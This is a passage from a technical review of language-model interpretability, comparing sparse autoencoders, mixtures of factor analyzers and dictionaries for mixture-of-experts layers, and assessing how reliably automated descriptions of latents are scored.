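A meaningful latent also fails the test if its description is poor, or if it fires weakly on text unlike the strong examples that the description summarises. The finding therefore doesn't show that three quarters of latents are meaningless.

The mixture also had an easier test. It splits an activation into just two parts, a centre and an offset. Graduate students judged the offset by comparing the ten nearest and ten farthest activations in the region's subspace. They accepted it if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker in the distant group. An offset could therefore pass on any concept the students noticed, whereas an SAE latent had to fit a description written in advance.

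### What each method gives up

| Method | What depends on the condition | What all inputs share | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical SAE | Which children can fire, and what they mean | The parents | Any child whose parent fails to fire |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | A latent's value | The whole dictionary | Values with a meaning of their own, and encoding in one step |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | The axes and the coordinates | The noise variances | Single directions, and free combination of features |

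The mixture's largest disadvantage is that it usually assigns an activation to only one region. An SAE can describe a French film review with one latent for French and another for films, and a hierarchical SAE can use two parents. A mixture can represent both properties only if French film reviews have their own region or the film region has a direction for language. Other regions would need their own language directions, and nothing in the model links these copies. An activation unlike anything in the training data also goes to an existing region, even if it fits badly.

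The hierarchical SAE has a milder version of the same problem. If "French" is useful for describing both wines and laws, the "wine" and "law" parents may each need their own "French" child. The hierarchical SAE also cannot include a sub-concept that occurs only when its parent is absent. Hill and colleagues allow such negative sub-concepts in their classifiers.

### Who decides how many regions there are

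Shafran and colleagues chose the number of regions themselves rather than inferring it from the data. They used 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, and fixed the number of axes at ten as a practical compromise. At layer 18 of Gemma, the squared error fell from 5.43 to 4.68 and then to 4.48 as the number of regions increased, with no obvious point at which to stop adding more. Steering did not improve consistently. The average distance between the trained centres also depended on how they were initialised, and was 72, 108 or 144 for the three methods compared.

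Researchers choose the number of regions, as they choose the width of an SAE, but the number of regions also affects whether a concept is a region or an offset within one. With few regions, happiness and surprise might be two positions inside one "emotions" region, while with more regions each might have its own. The language model and its activations would be the same in both cases, so the boundary between the two emotions can't by itself be evidence of how the model divides them.

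A stronger test would be to train several mixtures with different numbers of regions and different random seeds, then check which activations stay together. Groups of neighbouring regions might prove more stable than single ones, because the parts of a split region would often stay close to each other. But in 39% of the cases the language model judged, none of the three nearest regions had the same theme.

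## Dictionaries for language models that route their own tokens

A researcher who fits a mixture of factor analyzers chooses the number of regions, and so helps decide what counts as a feature. A mixture-of-experts language model already divides its tokens among experts, and this routing is part of the model's computation whether or not anyone trains a dictionary.

A feature in a mixture-of-experts layer could be defined for the whole layer or for a single expert. Suppose two experts can both write the same direction for Java code. Later layers receive only the sum of the experts' outputs, not each expert's contribution. A dictionary trained on that sum needs one latent for Java, while separate dictionaries for the two experts need one each.

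### One dictionary for the whole layer

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an unrouted SAE on the summed output of each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token. Each SAE has 1,048,576 latents and a k of 100. They explain 87%, 75% and 92% of the variance, respectively.

Although these SAEs process only the sum, simple algebra shows how much of a latent's value came from each expert. Let gⱼ be the router's weight for expert j and uⱼ that expert's output. The layer's output is

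y = Σ gⱼuⱼ

An active latent with encoder direction w and bias b has the value z = w·y + b. Substituting the sum for y gives

z = Σ gⱼ(w·uⱼ) + b

Expert j therefore contributes gⱼ(w·uⱼ). The split is exact because the encoder is linear before the TopK step, and TopK leaves the selected values unchanged.

In an invented example, three experts run, the latent's encoder direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its bias is −0.2.

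| Expert | Router weight | Output | Output · encoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| B | 0.3 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −0.28 |

The contributions add up to 2.82, and the bias brings the latent's value to 2.62. The summed output, (1.9, 2.1), gives the same value.

To compare experts, Zhuo and colleagues drop the negative contributions and divide each positive one by the total of the positive ones. Expert A then has a share of 81% and expert B has 19%. They drop the negative contributions because an expert that completely suppresses a latent leaves it inactive, so the strongest suppression would never appear in the data. The shares therefore don't measure which experts suppress a latent.

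They then average each expert's share over the tokens where the latent is active, using 1.5 billion tokens of text. An expert "dominates" a latent if its average share is at least 20%.

| Dominant experts | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| One | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |

Uneven router weights could produce some of this concentration, so Zhuo and colleagues compared the weights with the contribution shares. At layer 30, the largest of the eight router weights averages 0.231 and the smallest 0.074, while the largest contribution share averages 0.512 and the smallest 0.005. Dropping negative contributions explains little of the difference, since it removes only 1.29 of the eight experts on average.

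The comparison still exaggerates how strongly latents depend on particular experts, because sorting contributions by size puts a large share first even when they are random. If all eight weights were equal, at 0.125 each, and the contributions were independent draws from an exponential distribution, the largest share would average 0.34, even though no expert would have any lasting connection to the latent. Repeating the measurement with random encoder directions would show how much of the 0.512 comes from sorting.

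Averaging over many tokens removes this problem from the dominance figures, but the 20% threshold is more lenient than it looks. Zhuo and colleagues compare it with 0.8%, the share each expert would have if all 128 contributed equally. But a narrow latent may fire on only one kind of token, which the router may always send to the same eight experts. If their shares followed the average router weights at layer 30, the top expert would have 23% and the next 17%, so the latent would have exactly one dominant expert even if all eight outputs matched it equally well.

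Narrow latents are common in a dictionary of this size. One fires only on the "<=" in the loop condition of a binary search. Since real contributions are more concentrated than router weights, many latents probably depend mainly on one expert. But the 57% to 62% of latents counted as having one dominant expert include some that get most of their value from other experts, each below the threshold.

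The latents with two dominant experts bear most directly on whether features belong to layers or to experts. Suppose a Java latent fires on 100 tokens, and experts A and B each have an average share of 50%. Each expert might supply half of the latent's value on every token, so the latent would describe something they produce together. Or A might supply all of it on 50 tokens and B all of it on the other 50. The two experts would then produce the same direction separately, and the latent would belong to the layer. The average shares are the same in both cases, but the experts' contributions on each token would distinguish them.

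### One dictionary per expert

The Gemma 4 dictionary of Bistras and Johnson, described in the first section, instead has a separate bank of latents for each of the layer's 128 experts. The language model's own router selects which banks are used. Each bank reconstructs its expert's output before the layer multiplies that output by the router weight and adds it to the other experts' outputs.

Excluding latents is less harmful here than in a Switch SAE. In a Switch SAE, the activation exists whichever dictionary expert the router picks, so an excluded latent might have matched it. If expert 76 of the Gemma layer doesn't run, it has no output for bank 76 to describe, so a zero in that bank is correct, though another expert's output may represent the same concept.

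To test whether the expert's identity helps, Bistras and Johnson compared this dictionary with three controls at layer 15 of the model's 30. Two of the controls assign banks by router rank instead of by expert, so one bank always handles the expert with the highest router score, another the second-highest, and so on. The third keeps 128 banks but randomly reassigns them to experts for every text sequence. Each dictionary can use up to 32 latents per token.

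| Dictionary | Total latents | Candidates per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank per expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 |
| Wide banks assigned by rank | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 |
| Narrow banks assigned by rank | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| One bank per expert, randomly reassigned | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 |

The wide control has as many latents as the expert dictionary, so the dictionary's advantage over it can't come from size. The narrow control has the same number of candidates as the expert dictionary. The random control has the same structure as the expert dictionary, but each of its small banks must handle the outputs of every expert.

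The expert dictionary leaves about 7% less variance unexplained than the wide control. This is the smallest gap but the most impressive, because the wide control has 16 times as many candidates per token. The comparison with the random control shows that a stable match between banks and experts matters a great deal when each bank is small.

Some of the advantage comes from the shape of the experts. Each one computes 704 hidden values and multiplies them by a fixed matrix to produce an output with 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the total. If four experts each wrote along a different axis of a four-dimensional space, a separate bank for each expert would need only one latent to reconstruct its outputs perfectly, while a bank shared by all four would need four. The separate banks would have this advantage even if the outputs contained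 no concepts. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge this problem but did not measure how much of the margin it explains.

They suggest comparing the dictionary with the experts' own neurons, which needs no training, but they did not run this comparison. An expert's output is a sum with one term per hidden neuron, so a researcher could keep only the four largest terms. They also did not test a learned router over the same banks, which would be useful for showing whether the language model's routes are better than learned ones or simply need no extra training.

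They also trained a transcoder, which predicts each expert's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. It explained 0.432 of the variance with one bank per expert, 0.347 with wide rank banks and 0.371 with narrow ones. The random version explained only 0.118, partly because nothing specified which of the eight selected experts a bank should predict.

These results come from one layer and ten million training tokens, so the wide control might catch up if it were trained longer or tuned separately. Bistras and Johnson already knew the expert dictionary's results when they trained the controls.

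The experiment shows that knowing which expert ran helps to compress its output. It doesn't show that the latents are meaningful or that each one belongs to a single expert. The researchers didn't label any latents or otherwise test whether people can interpret them. They also didn't intervene on any latents or measure how well the language model predicts text with the reconstructions inserted.

The figures also don't show whether separate banks reconstruct better than a global SAE. Zhuo and colleagues measure variance in the summed output, while Bistras and Johnson measure it in the experts' separate outputs. Errors in the separate outputs may cancel or accumulate when the layer adds them. The two studies also differ in their models, amount of training and number of active latents. Training both kinds of dictionary on one layer would allow a fair comparison. It would also show whether a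 global latent that comes sometimes from one expert and sometimes from another appears as two near-copies in the separate banks.

### Experts that receive unrelated inputs

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert usually handles several topics, because text contains many more narrow topics than a layer has experts. These topics are related under what they call domain specialisation (anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, for example) and unrelated under superposed specialisation. An expert might itself serve as a feature if it had one coherent job, such as processing Java code.

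They expect each expert to handle unrelated topics, partly because of load balancing, as the first section explained, and partly because of interference. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons without interfering with each other. Related topics often occur together, so putting them in different experts reduces interference.

To test this, Lasy and colleagues used OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer, and gpt-oss-20b, which has 32. Both models send each token to an eighth of the experts in a layer. For each expert, the researchers estimated which 20 SAE latents most influenced whether the router selected it. A language model described the latents, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

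An expert's 20 latents fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The number would be 1 if all 20 came from one domain and each domain formed one cluster, and about 16.6 if the latents were assigned at random to 50 equally large clusters. An expert's latents are therefore more alike than random ones but still cover many subjects.

The two reference points are only approximate. Anatomy and diseases might be separate clusters, so an expert that specializes in medicine could easily occupy more than one. If the clusters differ in size, the random figure would be below 16.6. The examples may be better evidence that a single expert can cover unrelated topics. For instance, the router selects one expert both for C and C++ preprocessor directives and for herbs and spices.

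Their method, RouterInterp, turns this mixture into a written description. It collects up to 45 influential latents per expert and finds passages where each latent is active. A language model then compares the tokens the router sent to the expert with those it sent elsewhere, and writes one description covering the different cases.

A second language model used the descriptions to predict which passages contained tokens routed to the expert. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of each expert's most frequent tokens. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.26. The descriptions therefore explain a good deal of the routing but leave much of it unexplained.

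*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another architecture, also found little domain specialisation in OLMoE. None of OLMoE's experts had a routing probability in one of 14 academic subjects that was at least twice as high as in any other.

Lasy and colleagues also discuss studies in which removing a few experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off, or in which some experts were used more for particular languages. Such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but the expert may also do other things.

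### Experts with narrower outputs

Studies of experts' outputs find clearer themes. Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents dominated by each expert at layer 30 and had GPT-5.5 describe them. For four experts, GPT-5.5 then judged how many of the descriptions fitted the expert's apparent theme. The last column gives the same figure for latents sampled from the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | This expert | Other experts |
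|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These percentages count dictionary entries, not tokens. If Java is represented by many latents that each fire rarely, expert 50 could have a large majority of Java latents even though most of the tokens it processes are not Java.

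The four experts are also among the clearest. GPT-5.5 labelled one of the others "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and another "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". A third covers string manipulation and recipes, much like the mixture of preprocessor directives and spices in RouterInterp. GPT-5.5 had to keep each label to nine words and drop any themes that did not fit, so some of the tidier labels may omit other themes.

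Some experts specialise in the form of text rather than its subject. When GPT-5.5 sorted the 128 labels into 11 groups, it placed 21 experts in a group for features such as punctuation, document structure and garbled characters, compared with 28 in computing and 20 in mathematics and reasoning.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reached a similar view by labelling whole experts without an SAE. For each expert, they ranked passages by how much it added to the residual stream, measured as its router weight multiplied by the length of its output vector. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label from the top 20 passages and the tokens that the expert's output made more likely.

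Many of the labels describe small tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical suffixes, and one in Qwen3 deals with Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8 when another model used them to recognise passages on which the expert was active.

Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE and got an average of only 0.31 on their own test. Herbst and colleagues' test used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67 on it, compared with 0.26 on Lasy and colleagues' test. According to Lasy and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues also used positive passages on which the expert was most active, and their scorer accepted looser matches.

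The choice of positive passages alone could produce a large gap. Suppose the router sends an expert 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are Java code, and the expert's output is ten times larger on those 100. The passages with the largest outputs will all be Java, so the label "Java code" will do well on a test made from them. But if every token sent to the expert counts as a positive case, a perfect Java detector finds only 10% of them, and its F1 score is 0.18. Lasy and colleagues found signs of this problem in OLMoE, where 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

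The studies therefore disagree about specialisation partly because they measured different things. The router can send an expert many kinds of tokens even if the expert makes a large difference to only a few. In Zhuo and colleagues' data, the words most often routed to the expert for algorithms and fitness are "the", "and" and "of", which are unrelated to either theme.

The choice of model may also contribute to the disagreement. Qwen3 has two to four times as many experts per layer as the models Lasy and colleagues studied, so each expert has fewer topics to cover. Applying both methods to the same model would show how much of the disagreement remains.

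Herbst and colleagues also tested their labels on new sentences. For an expert linked to common phrases, the sentence might be "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should run on "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer, or at least among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight adds little, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected if it used all experts equally.

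This test is evidence that the labels predict when experts run. It is weaker evidence about what the experts cause, because the researchers estimated each expert's direct effect on the target word rather than removing the expert to see what changed.

### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

An expert can handle unrelated topics and still have neurons that each respond to one thing, such as one neuron for import statements and another for herbs. Evidence about individual neurons therefore can't show whether the expert as a whole has a single meaning.

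In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. The networks compressed 100 synthetic properties into 20 dimensions, either in one ordinary network or split among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, fewer properties shared each dimension. Properties handled by different experts can't interfere, because each expert has its own dimensions.

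The ordinary network represented more properties and reconstructed them better, although the gap was small when there were many experts. Chaudhari and colleagues call a representation monosemantic when its directions overlap little. As the first section showed, neurons can respond to several concepts even when the directions are perpendicular, so the experiment isn't direct evidence that individual neurons would respond to fewer concepts.

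Herbst and colleagues looked for cleaner neurons in 12 trained models. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX, and trained simple classifiers to detect them using between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron detects a concept as well as 64 do, the model has probably devoted a neuron to it. In mixture-of-experts models, single neurons often did nearly as well as 64, and much better than single neurons in standard models. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat the standard model OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many.

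Two aspects of the test favour mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer and, in these models, from any expert, so there were many more sets of neurons to choose from than in other models. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. The examples were balanced before this step, but the router may send an expert mostly positive ones. If 90% are positive, a classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron.

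These problems might also explain part of the finding that neurons are cleaner in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral 8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3, which runs a sixteenth. But Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so there were fewer to choose from. A fairer test would search the same number of neurons in both kinds of model and use the same balance of examples.

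### Models built for readable routing

Some researchers have designed language models whose experts or neurons are meant to be interpretable without an SAE. Monet, an architecture by Park and colleagues, uses many very small experts. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half to form an expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts.

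In many of the published examples, an expert responds to something specific. One responds to chemical compounds and another to US states. The fragment "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian".

Removing experts provides stronger evidence. Park and colleagues took a version of Monet trained on code, deleted the experts that the router used mainly for one programming language, and measured how often at least one of 100 attempts solved a programming problem. Deleting the Python experts lowered this rate by 30.6 percentage points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. Deleting the JavaScript experts lowered it by 9.1 points for JavaScript and by an average of 1.4 points for the other languages. The design somewhat reduces general ability. On eight benchmarks, the largest Monet models averaged 0.503 and 0.511, compared with 0.520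 for a standard model of similar size.

Selective removal doesn't guarantee that single experts are readable, because the tests remove whole groups of experts. Experts that share a half are also not independent. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, suspect that this dependence is why Monet did badly in their comparison.

The language models were trained on transcripts of chess games, where the researcher knows the true state of the board. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single detector for each property of the board. Reconstruction measures how well the detectors together recover the board. All the models use the same number of parameters per token.

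| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, GPT-2 design | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Yang and colleagues based their own design, MoE-X, on the observation that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are zero, because the neurons of unselected experts have a weight of zero. MoE-X makes the selected experts sparse as well, by using ReLU in their neurons and a router that gives higher scores to experts predicted to have few active neurons.

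ReLU accounts for most of the improvement over a standard mixture of experts. It raises reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 without the new router, and adding the router raises it to 0.840. Coverage hardly changes. Width may matter more than routing, since a standard network with 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53 in a preliminary experiment.

Yang and colleagues tested how well descriptions of individual neurons predict which passages of ordinary text activate them. The small MoE-X scored about the same as an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, and the medium MoE-X scored higher. But the medium model is much larger than GPT-2 small, so its higher score may not come from MoE-X's design.

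In Mankash and colleagues' Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), each expert receives the full activation but writes to only one coordinate of the layer's output, whereas a selected expert in an ordinary mixture of experts can write to all of them. Each layer has 768 experts, one for each output coordinate. The router selects 38 experts per token, and the other 730 coordinates are zero.

Only one fixed expert can then supply each coordinate's value, which removes the ambiguity in Zhuo and colleagues' latents with two dominant experts. This assignment is guaranteed only for one layer's output, since later layers can mix the coordinates again.

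To score readability, Mankash and colleagues had a language model describe a coordinate from 20 passages that strongly activated it, then rate how well the description fitted 20 new ones. They call the average rating r, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vague description such as "technical text" could score well on almost any coordinate, so they also measured q, the rating when the description came from a different coordinate. The final score is

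specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

| Representation | r | q | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, output coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts, output coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| MoWE, output coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| SAE on the standard model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| SAE on MoWE | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

The standard mixture of experts has the highest r but the lowest specificity, because its descriptions fit other coordinates almost as well. Herbst and colleagues tested the hidden neurons inside experts, so their results don't contradict this. Even if those neurons are clean, the layer sums the experts' outputs in the same coordinates.

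MoWE's coordinates are about as specific as the latents of an SAE trained on the standard model. When Mankash and colleagues randomly rotated the axes, MoWE's score fell to 0.384, while the standard model's stayed at 0.375, so the choice of axes matters in MoWE. But a MoWE coordinate is zero on about 95% of tokens, and rotation also destroys that sparsity. Sparse coordinates may be easier to describe whether or not each has its own expert. Testing a standard model trained to have equally sparse outputs would distinguish the effect of sparsity from that of separate experts.

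One case study tested whether coordinates affect the model's predictions in the way their descriptions suggest. After "A right angle is 90", the MoWE model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. Setting four coordinates with labels about numbers and measurement to zero lowered the probability to 0.670. The change is small, but the drop in the underlying score was about 12 times the 95th percentile of drops from zeroing random sets of four coordinates in the same layers.

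MoWE's outputs are readable, but it predicts text much less well than an ordinary mixture of experts. After training on 10 billion tokens, MoWE had a prediction loss of 2.417, against 2.22 for the ordinary mixture, which used 3% more computation and a third more parameters. A standard model with the same computation per token as MoWE had a slightly higher loss, 2.452.

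## How reliable explanations of route-dependent features are

Researchers also label and score SAE latents with automated tests like the one Mankash and colleagues ran on MoWE's coordinates, because a dictionary has too many latents to label by hand. Routing complicates these tests because a latent can be inactive even on a text that matches its description perfectly.

### How a latent gets a description and a score

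First, a language model called the explainer reads texts that activate the latent and describes what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, is then given only this description and a mixture of new texts, and predicts which of the texts activate the latent.

Kim and colleagues used a version of this for their 16,384 latents. They collected 20 activating texts per latent, five from each quartile of activation strength, to include weak activations. Three explainers supplied descriptions, and each description received three scores. The detection score measures how well the scorer separates activating texts from non-activating ones. The fuzz score measures how well it distinguishes correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the description and the texts, without using a scorer. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing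 gives 0.5.

A detection score combines two rates. If the scorer recognises 45 of 50 activating texts, its true positive rate is 0.9. If it rejects 40 of 50 non-activating texts, or negatives, its true negative rate is 0.8. Because the two sets of texts are the same size, its accuracy is the average of the two rates, 0.85.

The test rarely catches missed cases because the negatives are usually random texts. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions coffee and a coffee latent fails to activate on half of those texts. Fifty random negatives have only about a 2.5% chance of including a missed case, so the latent can get a perfect score despite missing half of the texts that mention coffee.

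A description can fail in four ways, and each calls for a different test:

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires on texts outside the description | A "coffee" latent fires on "coffin" | Sample activating texts of all strengths |
| The latent misses texts that fit the description | A "coffee" latent ignores "crema" | Write new texts that should activate it |
| The description fits other latents equally well | One layer has five "coffee" latents | Swap descriptions between similar latents |
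| The description doesn't predict what changing the latent does | A "tourism" latent promotes "Malibu" | Change the latent and record the output |

### Firing outside the description

The "coffin" example comes from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, which tested public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket", so the latent's effect matched the token rather than the label.

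Another latent, whose label mentioned exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on exposure in photography. A third had a label about climate change but fired on almost 97% of tokens. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how often such failures happen. The researchers also found latents that behaved consistently, such as one in layer 18 that fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

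A better description can fix some of these failures. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tests a description and then revises it. The agent tests the description on texts that should activate the latent and on near misses that should not. Near misses are harder than random negatives because they are close in meaning to the described concept. For a coffee latent, a near miss might be a sentence about tea. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, the input score, which combines performance on both kinds of text, rose from 82% to 91%.

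### Missing cases that fit

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directly for missed cases. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate the latent. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so bad wording can't lower the result.

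The sensitivity test used a dictionary of about one million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten texts. If the texts were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82 but could hardly explain the 23.

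Poorly written test texts don't seem to be the main cause either. Human annotators compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with real texts that did activate it, and judged 79% of the generated texts indistinguishable from the real ones. They judged 83% indistinguishable when the texts being tested were 24 real activating texts.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues took from SAEBench, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to reduce absorption. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but these results suggest it may not be the only one.

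The averages exclude 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the million-latent ones. To be included, a latent had to fire often enough to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and it had to keep firing when the researchers shortened those examples. The sensitivity of rare latents, and of latents that need a long context, is therefore unknown.

### Descriptions that fit several latents

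Layer 18 of Llama 3.1 has five latents with labels about coffee. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested each label with a list of ten terms chosen to suit it best, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture, and measured all five latents on every list. Only two of the five lists activated the intended latent most strongly. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but fired after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

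A detection test with random negatives would probably miss this problem, because any of the five labels can separate coffee texts from texts about other subjects. Mankash and colleagues' specificity score, which compares a label with one taken from another coordinate, detects labels vague enough to fit almost anything. But it could distinguish the five coffee latents only if the substitute label came from another coffee latent.

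### When the description does not predict the effect

A description based on activating texts shows what a latent responds to but not how it affects the output. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote separate descriptions of each latent's inputs and of the tokens it made more likely. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of 250 latents. Among those 215, the two descriptions expressed the same concept in only 29% of cases, different but related concepts in 64%, and concepts with no established connection in 7%. A latent for tourism promoted the names of destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai", and one for "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst".

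A language model predicts what comes next, which often differs from what it has just read, so these figures don't mean that 71% of the labels were wrong. A researcher could have guessed that a tourism latent would promote destinations. The 7% are more worrying, because neither description would help anyone predict the other. A language model helped classify the pairs and the authors reviewed them, so the line between related and unrelated pairs is partly a judgement.

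Even an accurate description of one effect may not hold in other contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model twice with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, once with a given latent and once without it. The latent's effect is the difference between the two runs in logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts per latent and averaged the cosine similarity between the effects.

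Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If no other scores change, the two effects have a cosine of 0, although the latent did the same job both times.

The first group of latents came from a task about which country a city is in. The table covers those with effects in at least eight contexts. The last column counts latents whose effects showed some structure in a few dimensions but did not all point the same way.

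| SAE | Latents analysed | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Another group of 239 latents came from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying and translation. Only 3 of them had one consistent direction, but latents in this group were still important to the model. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing random sets of nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

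Consistent effects may be rare partly because of the method. Hoang and colleagues kept every effect above numerical zero and rescaled them all to the same length, so a latent with almost no influence counts as much as a powerful one. The latents also came from particular tasks and a single layer. But the prompt-dependent latents seem unlikely to be weak, since removing them did so much damage. A description such as "helps copy a word" may be accurate for these latents even though a fixed list of promoted tokens would not be.

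### What a good score proves

Kim and colleagues also used their more carefully labelled reference set of 233 latents to compare automated scores with human judgement. A rule based only on scores and decoder similarity identified 10% of the noisy latents, those whose activating texts had no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of them as well explained. The three interpretability researchers in the study identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy latents.

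The rule was lenient because it accepted an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stricter cutoff would probably catch more noisy latents but also reject more good descriptions. The researchers were worse than the rule at recognising well-explained latents.

Comparing a pattern with a random baseline can show whether it is stronger than chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M. It paired each latent with an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, that had similar correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about a text's sentiment. A classifier used both sets to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The method selected 129 latents that mattered sufficiently more than their knockoffs, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

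Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test supports only a narrower claim, because a latent for commas could be real but unrelated to sentiment. The guarantee on false discoveries also depends on treating the latents' values as Gaussian, which is a rough approximation for values that are often exactly zero.

A more demanding baseline is an SAE that has learned very little. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders performed about as well as trained ones at editing the model's behaviour and at detecting concepts with a few latents. Those tests did not score descriptions. Using the detection test to score descriptions of a random SAE's latents would show how much of a good score comes from training the dictionary. A latent could score well above that baseline and still not be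 repeatable, since some latents with clear descriptions have no match in other training runs.

### Detection results for routed dictionaries

Mudide and colleagues ran a detection test on 1,000 random latents from each SAE, using random non-activating texts as negatives. At equal compute, descriptions of Switch SAE latents did about as well as those of TopK latents. At equal width, the scorer correctly identified more of the activating texts for Switch latents than for TopK latents, but it also misclassified more of the negatives.

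Switch SAEs may have duplicate copies of frequent latents, which are easy to recognise but produce more false positives. Routing can explain the false positives, because each copy fires only on texts sent to its own expert. Suppose a concept occurs in 20% of texts, the router divides those texts evenly among eight experts, and every expert has an identical latent for the concept. Each copy then fires on 2.5% of all texts, and about 18% of the remaining 97.5% also contain the concept. A perfect scorer with an accurate description would predict that the latent fires on those texts too, so its true negative rate would be 0.82, compared with 1 for a single latent in an unrouted SAE.

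The paper measured duplication only in the equal-width SAEs, so the equal-compute result doesn't test this explanation. A direct test would compare the true negative rates of latents with and without near-copies in other experts.

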